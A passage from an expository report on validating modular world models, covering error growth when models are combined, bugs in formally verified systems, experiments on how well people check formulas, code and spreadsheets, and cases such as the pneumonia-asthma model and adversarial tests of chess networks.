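Petty warns in *Modeling and Validation Challenges for Complex Systems* that the least accurate component may limit the accuracy of the whole model, as when a detailed model of a vehicle runs on a crude model of the terrain. But under the formula, a large L can make the combination much less accurate than either component, and an expert who approved the first module's tolerance may not have known the value of L.

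A planner also feeds each state the world model predicts back into the model to predict the next one. If every step adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total error is at most e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After n steps the bound is e(L^n − 1)/(L − 1), or ne if L is 1.

| Amplification L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
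|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5e | 9.9e | 10e |
| 1 | 10e | 50e | 100e |
| 1.1 | 16e | 1,164e | about 138,000e |

For L = 1.1 and n = 50, L^n is about 117.4, so the bound is (116.4/0.1)e, or 1,164e. An error of one millimeter per step could grow to more than a meter. When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the model runs. For L = 0.9, that limit is 10e. L may be below 1 for a robot that keeps correcting its position against markers on the walls, since each correction removes part of the old error. These bounds are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel. But amplification severely limits some models. Petty cites an estimate that weather forecasts can't be useful beyond about two weeks even with a perfect model, because small errors in measuring today's weather keep growing.

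The formula isn't much use near a threshold. If the robot is just outside the lift when the fire alarm sounds, it stays on the third floor, and if it is just inside, it goes to the ground floor. An error of a few centimeters in its position becomes an error of three floors, so no reasonable value of L holds at the doorway. Explicit models written as if-then rules contain many such thresholds.

Computer scientists have also defined distances between models that don't grow when the models are combined with others. *Interface Simulation Distances* (2012) proves this for two component interfaces that are each combined with the same third one. *Behavioural Preorders on Stochastic Systems* (2019) proves a similar result for a class of random processes, under mild conditions on how their timings combine. Engineers can use such results to replace a module with a slightly different one and still bound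 the effect on the whole. For modules with identical meanings, *An Algebraic View on the Semantics of model Composition* (2014) argues that swapping them should leave the meaning of the whole unchanged, and that designers have to build this property into the way they combine models. All of this work compares formal models with each other, so the distance from a model to an actual hospital still has to come from observation.

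### The composability theorems

Mikel Petty, Eric Weisel and Roland Mielke developed a formal theory of how combining simulations affects validity. As Page describes it, the theory treats a model as a computable function on lists of integers, so connecting two models means applying one function to the output of the other. A "perfect model" is one whose outputs correspond exactly to those of the real system. Under the theory's definition, as given in *A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), a composition is valid exactly when running it produces results close to those of a perfect model.

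The main theorem, which Petty attributes to a 2003 paper by the three researchers, is that for non-trivial models, valid components do not ensure a valid composition. For example, suppose "close" means within 1. The first perfect model returns its input x unchanged, and the hospital's version returns x + 1, which is close enough to be valid. The second perfect model multiplies its input by 10, and the hospital's version does the same, so it is also valid. When the hospital connects its two models, they return 10x + 10 instead of 10x, an error of ten times the tolerance.

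Most combinations may still be valid, and it may be possible to show that a particular one is. A participant in a mailing-list discussion about biomedical models summarized the proof as ruling out any assertion about the validity of a combination. Waites (2021), in *Credibility “for EACH USE”*, replied that this was very likely true in general, but gave two special cases in which modelers can say more. In the first, a system's rate of change is the sum of two parts, and a program can simulate the parts in turn over short time steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter. Physicists do this for particles in a synchrotron, with one model for the region near the magnets and another for the region far from them. The second case is Petri nets, a type of diagram used for chemical reactions, among other things. Modelers can combine Petri nets freely and still get well-defined behavior.

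Waites adds that whether someone wants this behavior is "a slightly different question". Likewise, the synchrotron's small error is measured against the combined equations, which could still be wrong about the particles. His examples are therefore mostly about verification. Validity carries over to the combined model if both models are exact for every input they will receive, or if the modelers know L and choose tolerances that keep e2 + L × e1 within the tolerance for the whole.

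Selecting the components is also hard. Page reports a proof by Page and Opper that choosing a set of components to meet given objectives is NP-complete, even when the components' descriptions are enough to evaluate any set. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently, and 40 components have about a trillion possible subsets. Petty, Weisel and Mielke extended the analysis to cases in which two models each meet an objective but their combination does not.

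The definition of validity is also hard to apply in practice, because no hospital has a perfect model of itself. Observations and expert judgment have to take its place. Petty thinks expert judgment is less reliable for behavior that emerges from interactions, because experts may misjudge how likely such behavior is or have little direct knowledge of it. He recommends teams of experts with planned scenarios, and validating both the components and the complete model, much as programmers test units of code and then the whole system. If the complete model fails, it may be hard to tell whether the fault is in a component, and which one, or in an interface.

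Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan, who studied the hidden assumptions in a simulation of a falling body, note that modelers who join simulations have to validate the combined model and then the combined program that implements it. These checks can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible states grows exponentially as components interact. Szabo (2010), in *Composable Simulation Models and Their Formal Validation*, observes that with current techniques, it takes less computation to show that a combination is invalid than to show that it is valid. She therefore runs the less demanding tests first and reserves the demanding formal comparison for the models that pass. Morse (2021), a defense simulation specialist who joined the same discussion as Waites, wrote that her field had struggled with composition for decades and hadn't solved it. Searchable catalogs with links to validation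 reports help users discard unsuitable models, but users still have to validate what they build from the rest.

### Bugs in formally verified systems

Software with machine-checked proofs provides evidence about where errors remain after careful work on the parts. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent, and each has proofs that its code follows a protocol for doing so. The researchers read code, wrote tests and simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

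| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation of the protocol | 0 | None |
| "Shim layer" between the verified code and the operating system or network | 11 | Chapar accepted duplicate network packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was already true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that any program had passed, even a plainly false one, if the prover crashed |

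The researchers searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for protocol bugs, and found none in the verified protocols. Four unverified systems in practical use had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and the search methods were different. Still, finding none is good evidence that the proofs worked. A fault in verified code survives only if a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it.

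Most of the bugs were failures of step 3 of the assume-guarantee rule. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's complete request, but it might return only part. Another Verdi bug was closer to an omission, because the function responsible came from verified code whose proof didn't cover memory use. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could exhaust part of the leading server's memory and crash it.

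One of the two specification bugs is in dispute. IronFleet's code prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice, but its specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that the relevant consistency property, as they understood it, didn't include this protection. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. So two groups of specialists disagreed about whether the same formal specification was missing something.

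The faulty interface components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of what the proofs took on trust. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. A team with limited time should therefore probably assign many of its reviewers to these interfaces. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that focuses on them and detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it might do worse on new ones. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, similarly concludes that working code is only as reliable as its implementers' assumptions.

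A world model made of modules would need the same attention where the modules connect, but its assumptions are harder to test. For example, testing an assumption about how nurses behave in a fire is much harder than duplicating a network packet on purpose and watching what happens.

### World models built from modules

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that AI agents build their world models from reusable, verifiable parts. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a small program describing it, in a formal language that a verifier can check. The verifier would return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The agent could then build new behavior from parts that had already passed verification, such as local controllers and programs describing local dynamics.

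Delgrange describes the relation between the learned model and the environment as a contract that the agent must maintain continuously by measuring the model's error as new data come in. In his example, a delivery robot trained in the main corridor of a warehouse finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its data don't include the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the agent has more data. Delgrange says current methods of estimating the error are often too static for this because they assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't give a bound on the error of a model assembled from several parts.

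The simplest bound of that kind adds up the modules' error rates. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires the whole model to be wrong at most once in 100,000 steps. If the model has 20 modules and any module's error can spoil a step, an equal split allows each module one error in 2 million steps. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes 6 million error-free steps per module, and about twice as many for 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once. Testing the assembled model directly takes 300,000 steps. A single hospital would therefore need more testing to get the same guarantee by checking modules separately.

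The advantage of modules comes from sharing them. If 1,000 hospitals have the same lift and each records one step a minute, together they collect 12 million steps in a little over eight days. A hospital can rely on that shared record if its own lift gets similar use, including similar robots and alarms. It can't rely on other hospitals' records for a module about how the nurses on one of its wards use the corridor, because no other hospital has that ward.

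## Experiments in which people check readable models

A hospital depends heavily on readers to point out errors in a module about its own nurses. Researchers have measured how well people do this kind of checking with temporal logic, price formulas, program code and spreadsheets. The researchers usually knew the right answers in advance, so they could count the errors people caught instead of asking whether people felt they understood.

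### Capture the flag in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. A formula in signal temporal logic, or STL, can require a robot to stay a meter away from people throughout a trip, or to reach the ward within the next 20 minutes. Engineers use such formulas to constrain a robot's plans and often recommend them as human-readable. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this claim with 62 adults in their 2023 paper *STL*. Some participants came from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving its properties.

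Each participant judged 30 cases. Each case showed a small grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents who never moved, along with an STL specification that blue's plans had to obey. Blue won by bringing the flag home while avoiding red. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could obey it, or that it was invalid because a plan could obey it and still lose.

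On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each. Participants saw some as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole explanation either.

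Participants were usually right when a specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

To approve a specification properly, a reader has to check that no bad plan meets it, but it's easy to approve one after picturing only a good plan. Suppose a specification requires a hospital robot to reach the ward within 20 minutes and to stay a meter away from people. A reader pictures a sensible trip, sees that it meets both conditions, and approves. But a robot that reaches the ward in five minutes and then carries the blood samples to the laundry also meets them, and that one bad plan is enough to reject the specification.

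Participants' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). A hospital would therefore gain very little by choosing reviewers based on how confident they sounded.

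### Making readers show their work

If readers go wrong by stopping at the first good plan, making them work through several might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in a follow-up, *STL*, with 55 adults and a similar game. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid.

One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw example runs on the map before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three runs that obeyed the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

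| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs with software feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The drawing groups spent about twice as long, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each group had only about 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who gave up, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, though probably not a large one.

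Overall accuracy was 65% in this experiment, which had two possible answers, and 45% in the earlier one, which had three. Random guessing is right more often with two answers than with three, and accuracy exceeded it by 15 percentage points in this experiment and 12 in the earlier one.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the specification, although the instructions told them to draw only runs that obeyed it. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn runs that obeyed it. So a person could understand the constraints well enough to follow them and still overlook the losing plan. Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" seem to have relied mistakenly on a losing run that the specification ruled out.

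One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal within 30 steps. This is a search for counterexamples, which the task requires. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than laypeople or specialists in formal methods, but didn't test this.

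In the second experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the affirmation bias may depend on the task. Even without the bias, a reader who is right 65% of the time doesn't provide much assurance. Suppose she reads 900 valid specifications and 100 invalid ones, and is equally accurate on both kinds. She approves 585 of the valid ones and 35 of the invalid ones, so her approval raises the chance that a specification is valid from 90% to about 94%. She also rejects 315 valid specifications and 65 invalid ones, so about five in six of her objections are mistaken, and an engineer who has to investigate all 380 may well start to ignore them.

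### What training adds

Siu and colleagues also examined the evidence other researchers had for calling temporal logic interpretable. They searched for papers published between 2012 and 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited relevant work from the social sciences. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

Some earlier experiments, which Siu and colleagues review, did test people with training. Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists who knew Z, a formal language for specifying software, did not always reason logically about what they read. They sometimes treated a case as relevant because its wording matched a rule's, even when the rule didn't apply. If a specification referred to real-world things, they fell back on everyday reasoning about them.

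That last result is awkward for explicit world models, because meaningful names are much of what makes them readable. A fire officer who sees the words "fire door" in a formula may judge it by what she knows about fire doors and overlook what the formula means. Her knowledge is the reason to ask her, but she has to work out exactly what the formula means before she compares it with what she knows, and people don't naturally keep those steps separate.

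Students taking a course on specification did better in a study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer. They interpreted symbols in Z correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Their scores fell as the questions required more reasoning. In Vinter's experiments, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

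Ben Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a relative of STL. Participants made many mistakes when translating English into formulas but tended to do well when translating formulas into English, which is mildly encouraging for plans in which a machine writes the model and a person reads it. They also judged whether a given sequence of events obeyed a formula, and were more accurate at this than Siu's participants were at capture the flag. However, they checked only one sequence at a time, while validating a specification means considering every sequence it allows.

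### Apartment prices with the formula visible or hidden

Temporal logic may be an unusually difficult language, so it helps to look at a model that almost anyone can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and a fixed amount for each square foot. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price, and the model had either two features or eight. Nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

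A short, visible formula helped people predict what the model would do. In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula were off by $132,000 on average when guessing its output, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 for the other groups. Participants who saw all eight weights made the worst guesses, worse even than those who saw none, which suggests that even eight visible numbers can be too many.

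Near the end of the experiment, participants priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model greatly overpriced it because of the bathrooms. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't, although the researchers had expected them to be better at correcting the mistake. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

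The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated the prices of all the apartments on their own before they saw the model. Goldstein and colleagues proposed two reasons for the earlier difference. The visible weights may have drawn people's attention away from the apartment, so that they didn't notice how odd it was. Also, participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's output before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula often guessed well, so they had a number that was much too high in front of them when they estimated the price.

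The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and told some participants that an apartment might be an outlier, meaning an unusual case. It also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model overpriced both apartments, so a lower estimate in this table means a better correction:

| Average estimate | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
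| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected less than people who didn't. With the warning, both groups corrected more, and the remaining differences between them were not statistically significant. The problem therefore seems to have been attention more than understanding, and a short message largely fixed it. A hospital could add such warnings to its robot's model only if it could detect unusual situations.

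The screen showed that the model added $350,000 for a bathroom, no matter how small the apartment was. The researchers found this flaw by reading the weights, and used it to design apartments that the model would misprice. Participants were asked to price apartments, but not to judge whether the weights were reasonable. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who use a readable model every day than about people who audit one.

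### Reading code compared with running it

Software engineers have compared reading and testing more directly. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, which they published in a journal two years later, had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for faults in small programs. There were four programs with 34 known faults in total. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

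- In code reading, the person worked out what each small block of code did, combined the blocks into a description of the whole program, and compared this description with the specification.
- In functional testing, the person chose test inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing the code.
- In structural testing, the person chose inputs that would run every statement in the code, and then compared the outputs with the specification.

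The professionals found the most faults by reading. Reading found an extra 16% of a program's faults compared with the average for the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). It also found more faults per hour, even though the professionals mainly used functional testing in their normal work and the code contained no comments. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory also concluded in *A comparison of software verification techniques* that reading found the most errors at the lowest cost, but this appears to be an account of the same trial with professionals, not a second confirmation.

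The students didn't show the same advantage. In the larger group, reading and functional testing found similar numbers of faults, and both found more than structural testing. In the smaller group, the three methods did not differ significantly.

The methods also caught different kinds of fault. Functional testing found more control faults, in which the program takes the wrong path for some input. Reading found more interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. That is encouraging, because wrong assumptions between parts also caused most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in formally verified systems. But Basili and Selby's readers could see the whole of a small program, while an expert who receives only the lift module can't see what the robot module assumes about it.

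Code readers also gave the most accurate estimates of what share of the faults they had found, and functional testers gave the least accurate. So reading formal text doesn't always lead to the overconfidence seen in the capture-the-flag experiment. It may have helped that the code readers had to write down what each part did and couldn't rely on a general impression.

Code reading did much worse in later experiments with students. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran a similar experiment eight times at four universities. Six of the runs, with 348 students, included code reading. Each program had 146 to 209 lines and seven faults. On average, students who read the code reported 47% of the faults. Testing based on the specification exposed 79%, and testing based on the code exposed 78%.

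Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Readers got credit only for faults they reported, while testers got credit for any input that made the program fail, even if they didn't notice the failure. If testers overlooked about 40% of the failures they produced, counting only the failures they noticed would make reading and testing equally effective. They probably overlooked fewer, but any they did overlook would make the true difference smaller than the measured one.

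Experience may explain much of the rest. The professionals in the earlier study had worked for ten years on average, and its students also did worse at reading, relative to testing, than its professionals did. The program matters too. Juristo and colleagues found that reading did almost as well as testing on one of their three programs and much worse on the other two, and they found no feature of the programs that explained the difference. Attempts to combine the many experiments of this kind have not settled whether reading or testing is better.

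In all of these experiments the readers had a specification of what the program was supposed to do. A careful reader could notice if the code didn't produce an error message that the specification mentioned. Students found some kinds of omission more easily than some kinds of incorrect code. The hospital has no such document for its ward, so the fire officer and the nurses have to compare the model with what they remember and know, which makes omissions much easier to miss.

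### Spreadsheets, and what a second reader adds

Spreadsheets are probably the most common explicit models, and the people who check them are often experts in the subject rather than in programming. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. The students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups.

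If three readers each find 63% of the errors independently, together they should miss 0.37³, or about 5%. Panko's groups missed 17%, which is less than half the 37% that a single reader misses but more than three times the rate expected from independent readers. We would expect this gap if some errors are hard for everybody to find, but it could also arise when one member talks another out of a correct objection.

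In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), Salvatore Aurigemma and Panko tested whether planted errors are easier or harder to find than natural ones, using errors people had made while building spreadsheets. Human inspectors did about as well as in the earlier experiments. Two automatic checking tools, one of which came with Excel, were almost useless on the same errors. The tools looked for suspicious patterns in formulas, so they would miss an error such as using last year's tax rate, which creates no such pattern.

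### Help from language models

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to turn ordinary English requirements into formulas. The paper notes that people without training in formal methods will find it hard to tell whether a formula matches the original meaning, even if it is well formed. To help them check, the model also writes a brief explanation that links each part of the requirement to a part of the formula.

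This should make it easier to see where a formula came from. It is less clear whether it makes errors easier to catch, since English versions of the specifications didn't improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment. If a model mistranslates "within two minutes of a call" into a formula about something else, its explanation may still describe the requirement correctly, and the reader would then approve the wrong formula. An explanation that a separate program derives from the formula alone wouldn't have this problem, though it might be stilted and hard to follow.

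In other experiments, critiques written by a language model helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries of documents. Summaries are easier to check than temporal logic, since the reader can look up the original document. Still, a critique directs attention to a particular weak point, much as the outlier warning did for apartments. Both improved people's performance without teaching them anything about the model.

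Hurley and colleagues propose a version of this for STL. A program can calculate how narrowly a run satisfies a formula, so it could search for runs that barely satisfy the specification and show them to the reader. For the hospital, one such run might have a robot staying exactly a meter away from a patient while blocking the only door. The reader would then judge a specific situation instead of having to imagine every possible one. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, since a reader who has to choose can't approve everything.

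### How close these readers were to expert auditors

Most of the participants lacked the expertise a hospital would look for when hiring someone to check a model. In the first capture-the-flag experiment, 49 of the 62 had little or no familiarity with formal methods, and the apartment experiments recruited laypeople. Only the 32 professional programmers were doing something close to their normal job, and theirs was also the group in which reading compared best with testing. Siu and colleagues decline to draw direct conclusions from their results about how people would validate robots in practice.

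Domain knowledge had almost no role in the experiments with formal text. The rules of capture the flag define winning completely, so participants needed only what was on the screen. The answers were therefore easy to mark, but the experiments tested whether people could work out the consequences of a specification. A fire officer who objects that powered doors stop working in a fire is using knowledge from outside the model. She might be much better at that than any participant was at capture the flag, though reviews of medical ontologies have found that experts sometimes disagree.

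The participants also had little time to learn. In the second capture-the-flag experiment, people practiced and judged ten specifications in a single session. NASA's professionals had a four-hour tutorial. Hurley and colleagues point out that the benefits of the teaching method they borrowed usually appear over a semester or more. A professional model auditor might improve a great deal if she regularly found out which errors she had missed.

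Other differences favor the participants. Their specifications had fewer than 100 symbols and their programs were at most a few hundred lines long, so they could give each one their full attention. Half of the specifications in the first capture-the-flag experiment were invalid, and participants earned money for each correct answer. An auditor checking 600 rules may read fifty good ones before a bad one, and by then she may expect the next one to be fine. Researchers can also only plant errors they have thought of, so a high detection rate for planted errors would be weak evidence of how many omissions an audit of the ward would miss.

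## Cases that compare readable models with opaque ones

The best-known case for readable models involves an error that nobody planted. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The plan was to estimate each patient's risk of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

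Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each fact about the patient. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients, because of something they had read in a different model.

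### Asthma and pneumonia

That model came from a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read it, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This looked wrong to anyone with medical knowledge. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would have discharged people who are in much more danger than average without treatment.

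Testing the model on more hospital records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records would also have had intensive care and the rule would have improved the model's score. A clinical trial might have exposed it by sending asthma patients home, but that is the harm the check is meant to prevent. So a structural check found an error that a behavioral check would have missed or found too late.

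The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining a network without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive care, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct the error by changing one weight.

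Caruana and colleagues don't report a test of whether the networks had learned the asthma pattern. Each patient in one of the datasets had 46 recorded features, so a researcher could have switched asthma on and off in the input, watched the predicted risk, and then done the same for the other 45. A doctor could have checked the resulting list much as she would check a list of rules. This only works when the inputs mean something to her. A robot that steers by camera takes pixels as input, and no single pixel corresponds to a feature like asthma.

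Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up one curve per feature, such as risk against age, plus heat maps for ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk about the same data, describes it as being as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, so on this problem a readable model no longer had to be less accurate.

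The asthma effect showed up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, two patterns the original project had not recognized. That project had readable models too, so if these two patterns were in them, the readers missed them.

The curves revealed patterns whose causes are uncertain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains the two new patterns, but they want further investigation before anyone edits the model. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second might come from doctors treating very old patients differently, or from chance. Correcting the asthma weight also involves some guesswork. A doctor knows that the weight should be positive, but the records contain too few untreated asthma patients to show how large it should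 be.

The same paper also describes a larger readable model, with 4,456 terms, that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't carefully examine every term in a model this large, and suggest showing a doctor the terms that matter most for each patient. A doctor using the model this way would see a bad term only when it strongly affected the prediction for one of her patients.

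### Forty-six rules in twenty minutes

The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule partly by luck, because it was in a model that somebody read. In 2020, Efstathios Gennatas and colleagues turned this kind of discovery into a procedure called expert-augmented machine learning. A program learns rules from patient data, each describing a group of patients. Clinicians read the description of each group, without seeing its outcomes, and rate its risk relative to other patients. The researchers then rank the rules once by the clinicians' ratings and once by the data, and look for large differences between the two rankings.

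The disagreements in that first study revealed a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder, an unnoticed factor that distorted the apparent risk, as intensive care did for asthma. This is good evidence for premise 2, that experts who understand a part will notice if it is wrong. It also shows that the expert only has to disagree with the data, and someone else can find the error.

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used the method on children breathing through a tube in intensive care. Their model estimates whether a child will have come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. The data covered 1,436 intubations, divided into 56,378 four-hour periods, and the program reduced the training data to 46 rules. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated the rules. They took a median of 19.9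 minutes each, or less than 30 seconds a rule, for a total of roughly eight hours.

The clinicians mostly agreed with the data, and the review found no major problem in it. Removing the three most disputed rules raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second hospital, whose patients' data had not been used to build the program. At the first hospital, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814, which could easily be chance. Digitale and colleagues say the improvement was probably too small to matter clinically.

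Most of the improvement came from removing one rule, and it isn't clear that the clinicians were right about it. The rule applied to lightly sedated children who had been on the ventilator for about 12 hours. In the training data, none of them came off successfully within the next 12 hours, but the clinicians rated the group's chances among the best. The group's success rate was 20% among other patients at the same hospital and 40% at the second hospital, so the zero in the training data was misleading. However, Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the 12-hour figure and pictured children whom a doctor had already judged ready, so the improvement may have come from a mistake.

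A more basic limitation affected all 46 rules. The model counted a period as unsuccessful whenever the child was still on the ventilator 12 hours later, even if nobody had tried to remove the tube. Digitale and colleagues point out that it therefore mostly predicts when clinicians decide to try, not whether an attempt would succeed. A nurse who rates the rules one at a time is unlikely to discover this, because the problem is in their shared definition of success.

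Fast review also depends on having few rules. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, a similar project on adult vital signs, a program generated 3,198 rules, and a statistical filter cut them to 389 before clinicians helped choose among them. At 26 seconds each, one person would need nearly three hours to review 389 rules and 32 hours to review the 4,456 terms of the readmission model, and few clinicians would stay fully attentive for that long.

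### Chess networks that almost always move legally

Ordinary tests can make an opaque model look much better than it is. A language model gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan, but in 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by its routes and found that the map was physically impossible.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess networks more harshly in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 networks on lists of moves without giving them the rules. The networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games.

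Balogh and Jelasity then wrote a program to play white against each network. On every turn, the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It played 1,000 games against each network, each starting with the first ten moves of a training game. Every network made illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game.

The most robust networks were trained on 16 million games between people. One of them made an illegal move in just under 40% of its games against the program, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had looked reliable because it tends to return games to the kinds of position people normally reach. Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, whereas anyone who reads the rules of chess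 can see that bishops move the same way however long the game lasts.

Researchers often extract something readable from such a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the position of every piece from the network's internal activity. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes had little connection with how the networks chose moves. When they steered one of the better-trained networks into an illegal move by trying to confuse its probe, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe extracted. So an expert could correctly approve the extracted board and still learn little about what the network will do next.

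This is strong evidence that opaque models are hard to validate, but the test relied on an explicit model. The program needed the rules of chess to choose its own moves and to recognize illegal replies. To attack a robot's network in the same way, a hospital would need rules it already trusted, such as when the fire doors close. Such an attack can cover less when the ward's workings are harder to write down.

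### Code with and without the rules

Advocates of symbolic models sometimes treat reading a model and validating it as nearly the same thing. The Apperception Engine explains a sequence of observations by constructing a set of logical rules. In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) describe its theories as "human-readable and hence verifiable". They concede in a footnote that learned programs become less readable when they are large, but maintain that these programs are still easier to understand than a large array of numbers. That is probably true, but the observations in their experiments were tiny, at less than 300 bits per sequence.

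*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* measured the accuracy of code world models in three small simulated worlds, including a triage queue and a software team with a growing backlog. A language model wrote each world's rules as a program, and the program matched the true simulator in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. When the language model instead predicted each step directly, it made at least one error in every run.

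The language model had started from a correct description of the rules, though. A further experiment on the software-team world removed the description and gave every method the same 1,000 observed transitions:

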